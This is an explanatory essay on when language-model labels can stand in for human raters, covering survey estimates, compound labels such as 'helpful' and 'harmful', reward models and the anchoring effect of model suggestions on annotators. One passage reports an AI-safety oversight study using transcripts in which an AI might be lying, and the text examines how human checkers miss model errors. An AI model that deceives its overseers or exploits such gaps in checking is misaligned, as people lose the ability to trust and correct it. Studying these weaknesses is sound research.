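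Background information about raters helps a model predict a group's average response more than an individual's answers. In the study by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, telling a model about a rater's demographics barely changed its accuracy in predicting that rater's answers (from 0.587 to 0.589, where 0.5 is chance), but reduced its error in predicting the whole population's reaction from 0.191 to 0.132. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation between people rating the same item. Most of the remaining variation is personal, and much of it cancels out in an average.

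Part of the improvement in the averages may be less meaningful, because a model without this information predicts the same yes-or-no answer for nearly every rater, which puts its average close to 0% or 100%.

### What the case for estimates depends on

A buyer can't tell from a model's answers alone whether its group estimates are good enough. Running the model repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but not whether they are biased. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns that a large number of simulated answers can produce an estimate that looks precise but is systematically wrong.

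A model that gives more consistent estimates may also be more biased. Amin and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. That training cut the variance of its estimates from about 0.033 to 0.001 but increased their average bias from about 1 point to 10. The trained version was still more accurate for a single estimate, but its consistency would not have revealed the bias.

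Agreement between models doesn't rule out bias either. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed the true share by more than five percentage points, the second-best model was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

The buyer can establish a model's bias only with direct ratings of similar items from the group whose response is being estimated. One honest rating on each of 100 comments would be enough to notice that the model's estimates are 20 points too high on average. Those ratings would not reveal that the estimates are 20 points too high on half of the comments and 20 points too low on the other half, unless the buyer knew which comments to compare. A later section explains how to use such a sample to correct a model's labels.

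Real answers can also improve the model's estimates. Bang and colleagues asked models to estimate the views of twenty subgroups, such as younger voters. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a survey of 27 subgroup members, or 163 when the prompt included the whole population's actual answer. For men and women, though, assuming that each group matched the whole population was as accurate as a survey of 179 people, compared with 34 for the best model without that answer. A buyer who already has good overall ratings may not need a model to estimate the views of a very broad group.

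The evidence from Amin and colleagues also covers only averages. For one yes-or-no question, the share who say yes tells you how the whole group's answers are distributed. But on a five-point scale, an average of 3 could mean that everyone chose 3 or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. Buyers can ask a model for the share who would choose each point, as Bang and colleagues did, but even accurate shares wouldn't show whether the people who object to one comment are the same people who object to another.

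None of this helps a buyer whose raters secretly paste in model answers, because those raters don't ask the model to estimate how a group would respond. If a comment offends 30% of people and the pasted answer is "no", that amounts to an estimate of 0%, with a squared error of 0.09. This is about as accurate as the average of two honest ratings, however many raters paste the answer. The buyer also can't weight the model's answers appropriately or check them for bias without knowing which ones they are.

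The American Association for Public Opinion Research revised *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* in June 2026. Under the revised code, AI-generated responses don't count as coming from participants, researchers must tell buyers and readers that AI generated them, and nobody should call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". A researcher can publish a model's estimate of a group's responses under these rules by describing it accurately, but can't disclose AI-written answers that participants pasted in without the researcher's knowledge.

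### Judgements that need the people themselves

Some judgements count because particular people made them, so a model's prediction can't replace them, however accurate it is. For example, an election forecast doesn't elect anyone, even if it predicts the exact vote count. This objection is separate from the claim that models misjudge people, and it would still apply to better models.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, examined sixteen papers and products that explored replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen gave speed or scale as a reason. Agnew and colleagues argue that such replacement undermines the representation of participants' interests, their inclusion and power in development, and the understanding researchers gain from interacting with them. A more accurate model might reduce the loss of understanding, but it wouldn't give participants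 any say in the outcome.

People can also refuse to answer, or object to the question. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes a clinic that tests treatments on a model of a patient before treating him. It accepts that this may prevent harm where trial and error would be dangerous, but warns that the patient can become an object of prediction instead of a participant. It also warns that institutions may prefer simulations because real people would be slower, more expensive or more resistant.

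Paying people for labels doesn't necessarily give them a say. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) distinguishes asking a community to review finished results from involving it in choosing the scenarios, the people to model and the outcomes to measure. It also says the community should have a formal chance to contest how others interpret the results. An anonymous rater who marks 200 comments as offensive or harmless usually has none of these powers, so a rater replaced by an accurate, openly disclosed estimate loses paid work but little influence.

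The objection is much stronger when a buyer wants to claim that people have approved something. If a platform says that disabled users accepted its moderation rules, but a model only predicted that they would, the statement is false even if the prediction is correct.

Amin and colleagues concede that in high-stakes or normative settings, a decision by the affected people may outweigh statistical considerations, and they say their results don't contradict this. To check whether this applies to a task, a buyer can imagine that the model's estimate is certain to be right. A company that wants to hide comments most adults would find offensive would then have no further need to ask adults, but a company that needs a community's consent to a rule would still have to ask the community.

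## Labels that mix both: helpfulness, harm and preference

A rater who marks a chatbot's reply as "helpful" may mean that it was informative, kind or easy to act on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that raters who understand the word differently can disagree even if each is perfectly consistent, so asking the same people twice won't reveal the problem. "Harmful", "relevant" and "better" are ambiguous in the same way. Each mixes something a document or test could settle with something only people can supply, and a model may be a good source for one part but no source for another.

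### Splitting the label

A buyer can handle a compound label in four steps:

1. List the reasons why one item might deserve a better label than another.
2. Write a separate question for each reason.
3. Classify each question as a fact, the application of a rule, a population's response or a person's own state, using the four questions from earlier.
4. Decide who may answer each question, and store the answers separately.

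A buyer who needs a single score must then decide how much each part counts. The right weights depend on what the score is for, so neither raters nor a model can discover them. Keeping the separate scores is also useful, because a large change in one part can't be recovered from a single overall rating. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models scored chatbots' emotional support on nine qualities, each from 1 to 10. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the average of the nine fell by only 0.32 points, but the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44.

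### One answer to a medical question

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who sent a chatbot very similar accounts of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Suppose a buyer wants to label the first reply for helpfulness, and the developer's written policy requires the chatbot to send people with certain symptoms to hospital.

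| Part of "helpful" | What would check it | May a model supply the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply correct? | The advice doctors agree on for those symptoms | Yes, if it matches the doctors often enough |
| Does it follow the policy? | The policy's text, and its author where the text is unclear | Yes, if it matches the author often enough |
| Did the person understand it? | The person's answers to questions about what it told them to do | No, but it can draft the questions and mark the answers |
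| Did the person act well on it? | A record of what they did, compared with the doctors' advice | No, but it can make the comparison |
| Did the person like it? | The person's own report | No, it can only predict the report |

Even for the first row, the buyer has to choose whether the reference standard is the best advice at the time or the eventual diagnosis, because the two would give some replies different labels. A brain scan may later show that this person had only a migraine, but the advice to go to hospital was still right given the symptoms.

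Whether a reader acts well on a reply is an unusual fact label. A hospital's records can show whether the person turned up, but a model can't supply the label from the reply alone, because there is no fact to record until somebody has read the reply and acted. Asking a model "Would a reader act well on this?" produces a forecast, which the buyer can trust only after comparing similar forecasts with what people did.

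### Correct answers that don't help

Bean and colleagues measured how far a model's accuracy carries over to its users. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

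| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a chatbot, but was more likely to name a relevant condition (its odds were 1.76 times as high). A buyer who labelled these models "helpful" because they were accurate would have been wrong about how much they helped these users.

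The information got lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary details. Even when a model suggested the right condition, people often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The conditions that people finally listed were correct only slightly more often.

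The models' scores on exam questions didn't predict how well people did when using them. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the licensing-exam questions on a topic correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

The simulated patients succeeded more often than real people and varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. The slope relating simulated scores to people's was between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and close to zero for naming conditions, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell by the same amount. These slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model.

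Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and a current model would very likely do better on its own. It might also be better at asking about symptoms the user left out. They consider it unclear whether people using the model would benefit from these gains. Their participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or read the reply less carefully.

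### Feeling that one has understood

Asking readers whether a text is clear is much easier than testing them on it. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, did both. They took 50 medical abstracts that each had a human-written plain-language summary and used a language model to write six more summaries of each abstract. Mechanical Turk workers without medical training rated the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions, which were the same for every version.

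The workers rated the two kinds of summary about equally for simplicity, coherence and faithfulness, but answered more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Standard readability formulas wrongly scored the model's summaries as easier to read. Only one of ten automatic quality measures significantly predicted comprehension. It checks whether a program can answer questions from the text.

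All five of the readers' ratings in this study predicted comprehension to a small but statistically significant degree. The data are noisy, though. Only 34% of the responses passed a stricter check of attention and completion time, and the workers came from the platform where signs of AI use are most common. If some workers used a model to answer the comprehension questions, the real difference between the summaries could be larger than the measured one.

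*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reported a more favourable result for a newer model. Fifty people read three summaries written by experts and three that GPT-5.2 wrote for each of them after they had asked it questions about the research. Comprehension was higher with the personal summaries for 27 people and lower for 13, and average ratings rose on all nine scales. The study can't show which change helped, because everyone read the expert summaries first and the personal ones also differed in length, style and interactivity.

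In this study, average ratings and average comprehension moved in the same direction, but individual people's ratings had little correlation with how much they understood (no correlation was larger than 0.08). With only 50 people, the study could have missed a modest correlation. Ratings are still an unsafe substitute for a comprehension test, because they rose with comprehension in one comparison but did not reflect a difference in another.

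Many people can be wrong about whether they understood a text. In an earlier study, *Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information*, 514 people read summaries of chatbot answers. At least 89.5% called each summary clear, but for one summary, only 63.0% understood it correctly, so more than a quarter of the readers must have called it clear and misunderstood it.

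A comprehension label records both whether readers found a document clear and what they think it tells them to do, and a model can't supply either answer for them. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, had four models answer questions about hospital documents in the role of patients with various backgrounds, and compared their answers with those of 99 people. The models came closer to people on questions about the document's contents than on how clear it felt, and chose "I don't know" and "Not provided" less often than people did. On one long and difficult document, 23% of people's ratings of clarity and difficulty fell on two less favourable options that neither of the two models tested in a follow-up ever chose. A hospital that tested its leaflets on simulated readers would probably miss the patients who find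 them unclear or difficult.

### Whether the user was satisfied

Liking seems the easiest part to predict, because people often say what they like in reviews and comments. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, tested this with a tool that writes research reports tailored to the user's own papers. The tool did well on a benchmark with synthetic users and model judges. The researchers then interviewed 21 real users for 90 minutes each.

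These users were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced, but they identified nine kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed, such as overstating how much the user knew about a subject. When the researchers asked model judges to predict the users' satisfaction, none did better than always guessing the most common rating. The sample was small and came from one profession. The test was also demanding, because the judges had to predict how individual users would react to work about their own interests, and the earlier evidence suggests that models are much better at estimating averages.

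### Three meanings of "harmful"

The advice to lie down in a dark room might have contributed to a death, although most readers would consider it sensible for a migraine. Whether it also broke a rule depends on the developer's policy on headaches.

Actual injury is the hardest part to label, because a medical record shows what happened to the person but not what would have happened after a different reply. Researchers can estimate the difference by comparing groups, as Bean and colleagues did, but seldom for a single reply. Most labels presented as records of actual harm are therefore somebody's forecast of it. A model may supply that forecast if its earlier forecasts have matched outcomes, and a human rater should meet the same condition.

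A model may be used to label breaches of the policy if its labels match those of the policy's author closely enough, but it can only estimate perceived harm. A safety dataset with one column called "harmful" may contain all three kinds of label. If the buyer can't find out which question the raters were answering, it is safest to have people and the policy's author relabel a sample under separate headings before deciding whether a model could have done the labelling.

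### Search results and the person who searched

Companies that run search engines need to know whether a result is relevant, meaning useful to the person who typed the query. Only that person knows what they were looking for, but companies usually pay other people to judge in the searcher's place, and did so long before language models arrived. *Multi-stage Large Language Model Pipelines Can Outperform GPT-4o in Relevance Assessment* (2025) notes that the assessors who produced one widely used set of official labels didn't have the information need themselves and had to infer it.

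*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) explains why hiring more raters doesn't correct a mistake they all make. Some people search for a company's name because they want its website. If raters don't realise this, they will all undervalue the website.

Thomas and colleagues collected about 2.5 million pairs of results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which the person who had done the search judged one result better than the other. They chose the model and instructions that best reproduced these judgements. By this standard, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, compared with 24% for Microsoft employees and 19% for the best crowd workers. GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as typical crowd workers.

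Replacing the hired raters lost nothing here on average, because they had only been guessing at the searcher's view and the model's labels matched it more closely. But the result depended on having the searchers' judgements. In a separate experiment, Thomas and colleagues reworded one set of instructions in 42 ways without changing its meaning, and the model's agreement with the people who devised the queries ranged from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.72. Without those people's labels, nobody could have known which wordings worked better. Bing also has trained people relabel a sample of the model's labels every week.

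Later work supports the same division. In *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025), a model's usefulness labels predicted searchers' satisfaction better than its relevance labels did, and both predicted it better than hired raters' relevance labels. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), which had models mark the passages that made a document relevant, concluded more cautiously that models can greatly reduce the human work but can't replace human assessors. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a review, cites evidence that model and human judgements agree less about the top-performing search systems. This is a problem for companies because they most need the labels when choosing between two good systems.

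### What a reward model learns from comparisons

When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they usually use the raters' choices between replies to train a reward model, a program that gives any reply a score, and then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. In the standard version, the reward model treats the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as depending only on the difference between their scores:

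P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar replies 75% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the shorter reply higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. The table shows how that gap changes when 40% of the choices come from elsewhere.

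| Source of the labels | Choices for the short reply | Learned advantage of the short reply |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 75% | 1.10 |
| 40% from a model that always picks the short reply | 85% | 1.73 |
| 40% from a model that always picks the long reply | 45% | −0.20 |
| 40% from people who click at random | 65% | 0.62 |

As with the offensiveness ratings, random clicking only weakens the result, but a model's answers can reverse it. The chatbot then learns to give the replies the model would choose. If every label came from a model that always chose the short reply, the best-fitting gap between the replies' scores would have no upper limit, although in practice developers can limit it.

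A model's consistency helps when one reply is better for a reason that someone can check. If one of two replies contains a wrong dose, lay raters might choose the correct one 60% of the time and a good model 95%. The reward model would then learn more about correctness from the model's labels than from the raters'. A preference label usually reflects both correctness and taste, so a developer who replaces human raters with a model may gain accuracy and lose information about taste without noticing either change.

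### Training on AI feedback and on human feedback

Constitutional AI, the best-known early method, divided the work in roughly this way. As Anthropic described it in 2022, a model compared replies for harmlessness by applying written principles, while people supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared models trained on AI feedback with models trained on human feedback. Human judges liked the summaries from both kinds equally often. They rated 88% of replies as harmless when the dialogue model was trained on AI feedback, and 76% when it was trained on human feedback.

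Those results gave AI feedback credibility, but they concern old models and average ratings. Raters can prefer two chatbots equally often on average, even if each chatbot appeals to different people, or to the same people for different reasons.

In a paper presented in 2025, Lester Miranda and colleagues trained a program to decide which comparisons to send to human raters and which to a language model. Reward models trained on the mixture scored higher on a standard benchmark than those trained on either source alone. Human labels helped most on requests that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The benchmark mainly tests whether a reward model can detect the reply with an identifiable flaw, so the result is better evidence about correctness than about taste.

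A developer who has split the preference label could choose which comparisons to send to people based on the part being judged, as well as on difficulty. A model could compare replies for factual errors and breaches of policy, with specialists checking a sample. People like the intended users would compare tone, tact and how much explanation to give. This division fits the evidence from Balepur and colleagues, but it would need testing, because a reply's accuracy may influence how raters judge its tone.

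### Answers without a settled attitude

This division assumes that people have preferences to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't. They draw on research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave barely related answers when asked the same political question at different times. These people had no opinion but answered anyway, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording gives a different answer.

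Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in existing feedback data. In one dataset, a rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

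The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores differed, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. A second dataset, in which people rated how harmful various requests were, gives a better idea. Most ratings were fairly stable, even on this difficult subject. When two requests meant the same thing, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated two versions of a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

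Replacing human answers with a model's can distort a dataset even when the raters have no preference. One rater's answer about "Hi there!" may contain no information about that rater's values, but many such answers together show that there is no preference. When people without a preference choose between two greetings, their choices should split about evenly, and the reward model correctly learns a gap near zero. If a model supplies the labels and picks the same greeting every time, the reward model learns a strong preference that nobody holds. The replacement also removes the evidence that there was nothing to measure, because asking people again reveals that their answers are unstable, while a model may be perfectly consistent about a question on which people have no opinion.

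People's inconsistent answers don't always cancel out. In the harm dataset, the less consistent half of the raters gave ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. Part of the gap may instead arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

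Constructed preferences are harder to dismiss. If a user finds a reply evasive one day, that reaction is real even if the same user would have found the reply balanced on another day. A developer may want to know how often each reaction occurs, and a single verdict from a model would not show this. Offering raters a "no preference" option and repeating a small share of the items would help a buyer distinguish people who have no view from people whose view depends on when they are asked.

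Huang and colleagues go further and reject human raters as the standard for emotional support, because the raters agree too little with one another even when each conversation has many ratings. They instead trust model judges that agree with one another across five developers' model families and rank chatbots in the expected order. When pooled, the judges are more consistent than people. But the models' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40 in a set of support conversations, and at 0.15 on a measure that handles ties better. Huang and colleagues accept that their checks don't replace a comparison with people who use the same scoring guide.

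Low agreement among outside raters is a good reason to doubt their ratings, but a weaker reason to leave out the person who was looking for support, because that person can report whether the conversation helped whether or not anyone else agrees.

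## Human raters who consult a model

Many raters look at a model's suggestion and then decide on the answer themselves. Whether a buyer can reasonably treat the resulting label as human depends on how much the suggestion changed that answer.

A model's suggestion can bias the same rater through both anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to the first answer they see, whatever its source. Someone who sees the figure 40% before estimating how many adults smoke will probably give an estimate nearer to 40% than they otherwise would. Automation bias is undue trust in an answer because a machine produced it, as when a driver follows a navigation system down a road that is visibly closed.

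When an interface misleads raters on a fact label, a buyer can count the resulting errors. If it wrongly suggests that a photograph shows a stop sign and four of five raters accept this, the buyer can visit the junction and find that all four are wrong. On a response label, the same influence can look like an improvement. Suppose a comment would offend 30% of raters, but the interface suggests "not offensive" and half of those who would have objected go along with it. The dataset then records only 15% of raters as offended. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree rises from 58% to 74.5%, and the buyer can't use any document or test to discover that something went wrong.

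A model's suggestion may also change the rater's reaction itself. A rater who reads "offensive" before reading the comment may look for an insult and take offence. That rater's answer is honest, but it doesn't show how people react to the comment when they haven't seen a suggestion first.

### Suggested themes for quotations

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how a model's suggestions affect raters on an interpretive task. They recruited 410 people, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about vaccination and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had listed 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and raters marked the ones they found in each quotation. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if a majority marked it.

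A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, each in a different format: plain text, text that named AI as the source, or highlighted options in the form. The researchers also repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4's suggestions on 200 quotations from conversations in Boston.

Raters took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quotation compared with 54 seconds without them. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra time. Raters who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better or worse on the questions that checked their understanding.

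The suggestions changed the labels. The share of GPT-4's themes that a majority of raters chose rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the interface presented them. The share that all five raters chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form had the themes already highlighted. Raters accepted the suggestions whether or not the screen mentioned AI, which suggests anchoring more than special trust in machines, although some raters may have guessed the source.

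The researchers then used the human labels to score GPT-4 with F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly added themes. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as plain text, although its answers were the same both times. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

The findings about New Yorkers changed too. The control group found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in four quotations, which made it the rarest of the personal motivations for getting vaccinated. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found it in 19, which tied it for second most common. A health department using the second set of labels could easily conclude that statistics persuade people to get vaccinated.

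This doesn't prove that the control group was right. People working through a list of 20 themes will overlook some, and a suggestion may remind them of one that is there. The experiment had no independent record of what each speaker meant, so it can't distinguish useful reminders from deference to the model.

It also doesn't directly measure the effect on response labels, because the raters were interpreting other people's words, not reporting their own feelings. The effect might be weaker there, since people can compare a suggestion with the reaction they just had. It might be stronger for people with no settled view, since Ghafouri and colleagues argued that they construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind. Until someone measures the effect, a buyer should assume that suggestions influence reports of feelings to some degree, and shouldn't treat higher agreement among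 assisted raters as a sign of quality.

### Whether disagreement survives

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when the same annotators worked with and without a model. They labeled social media comments about the housing market for how concerned each comment was and what it blamed for high prices. In one round they worked alone, and in the other they edited labels from a language model. Agreement was much higher in the round with the model's labels, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift similarly between the rounds, so a difference in the comments is an unlikely explanation. Practice could still have contributed to the higher agreement if the annotators always worked alone first.

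The evidence from video is more encouraging, but weaker than it first appears. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 volunteers to mark events in surveillance-style clips and label each as normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five clips from scratch and five for which a model had already proposed events with labels and start and end times. The proposals cut the average time per clip from 190 seconds to 146, probably because marking events, unlike ticking a theme, involves a lot of mechanical work.

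Annotators agreed somewhat more when they had the model's proposals (0.67 against 0.62 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). Much of the change was in timing. The spread of start times fell by 27% and the spread of end times by 42%. Losing disagreement over exactly when an event began would matter to few buyers. The variety of labels, measured by entropy, hardly changed (1.17 against 1.18).

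That last figure is poor evidence that people kept disagreeing about what they saw. The researchers divided each clip into short intervals and pooled everyone's labels before calculating the entropy. The pooled labels are half normal and half abnormal if all the annotators call the first half of a clip normal and the second half abnormal, but also if half of the annotators call the whole clip normal and the other half call all of it abnormal. The measure can't distinguish complete agreement from complete disagreement in such a case. Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that meaningful disagreement survived.

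Their record of edits is more informative. Annotators left only 24% of the proposed events unchanged. They gave 50% a different label and adjusted the timing of 65%, so they weren't simply approving the model's work. But they deleted none of the proposed events, so the model may have influenced what they counted as an event even where they rejected its label.

### Catching a model's mistakes

On fact labels, a buyer can measure whether raters notice wrong suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", and participants judged whether it was correct. The researchers wrote these figures themselves, so they controlled the mistakes. They scored the last seven of the ten tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

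Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections, accepting more wrong figures but also rejecting fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work still made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which is a problem if the buyer is paying them to catch its mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct the rejected ones.

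Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of performance. A survey a week earlier had asked 1,230 of the participants what they thought of AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so some other difference between participants may explain it. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who were favourable to AI, so an ordinary online panel may be fairly trusting of AI.

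A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect, but it was only 75 pence and most people had little chance of winning it. Whether the AI's first three answers were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, so a buyer shouldn't rely on raters to become more careful when a model performs badly.

People caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke a reporting rule. Nobody in the experiment worked without suggestions, so it is unclear whether the low rate reflects undue trust in the AI or a rule that few people understood.

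### When help makes raters more accurate

Whether a model's suggestions improve raters' accuracy depends on what raters do when they disagree with a suggestion. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, raters working alone are right on 70%, and the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. The table shows what happens if raters answer first, see the model's suggestion, and then sometimes switch to it.

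| Raters switch when the model is right | Raters switch when the model is wrong | Final accuracy | Share of the model's mistakes that raters avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 70% | 70% |
| 60% of the time | 60% of the time | 76% | 28% |
| 60% of the time | 20% of the time | 81.6% | 56% |
| Always | Always | 80% | 0% |

If raters switch to the model's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, they become more accurate than they were alone but never more accurate than the model. To do better than the model, they have to reject its wrong suggestions more often than its right ones.

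Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a form of help that achieved this. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted relevant pages, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the raters' majority vote.

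The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or less, the raters' majority was right more often than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the raters' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, without showing the raters any AI suggestions.

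The researchers then gave nine separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output, while a tenth group worked alone. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3% when people saw the search results and quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict. No other form of help clearly improved accuracy. Where the AI's verdict was right, people who saw the evidence scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. Where it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so the evidence did not detectably reduce accuracy.

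Adding the reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Telling raters how confident the AI was didn't prevent this. Showing raters one argument for each side had no clear effect on accuracy in either case.

For the uncertain sentences, Jain and colleagues used the majority answers of raters who had seen the evidence, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the gain over the first round's 89.3% may have come from practice, because many of these raters could have taken part before. In a later round, individuals working alone reached 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer helped these more practised raters, and the AI's full output made them less accurate.

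A follow-up with other tasks was less successful. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight datasets, including factual questions and transcripts in which an AI might be lying. One form of help listed up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those where its confidence was high. On one dataset it filled in 96% of the parts, leaving people little to do except review its work.

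Overall accuracy, based on the most common answer of three raters, changed little. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's list and 64.5% with Gemini's parts. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Sonnet's list. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini's parts. People did better with help on the questions that the models got right, which offset these losses in the overall figures. The researchers collected the data for each form of help separately and could not confirm that they had assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

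The largest loss was on a set of factual questions, where Sonnet's list lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The model couldn't search the web when it wrote the list, so raters saw plausible answers without evidence for them. This fits the DeepMind result, in which people benefited from evidence but not from verdicts.

In one dataset, which concerned human responses, raters compared chatbot replies, and Shi and colleagues scored the raters against the preferences of the people who had taken part in the original conversations. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, only 16% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one, even though the screen didn't identify Sonnet's top answer. This suggests that offering several options isn't enough to protect an answer from a model's influence. It doesn't show how far a model can change what people say about their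 own preferences, because the raters were judging on someone else's behalf.

### Designing assisted labelling

A buyer who wants response labels should normally let raters answer before they see any suggestion. A model can often do any mechanical parts of the task without proposing a judgement. In the video task, for example, the interface could have shown when events started and ended but left the normal or abnormal label blank. For fact labels, the results from DeepMind support showing sources without the verdict.

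If raters see a suggestion, the interface can collect their answer first, then show the suggestion and let them change it. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people commit to an initial decision reduced over-reliance, and Shi and colleagues propose testing this for AI oversight. The buyer should store both answers. For a fact label, the buyer can check a sample of the changes to measure how often raters switched to a right suggestion and how often to a wrong one, the two rates in the table above. For a response label, the buyer should use the first answer, since the second shows only how easily the rater changed their mind.

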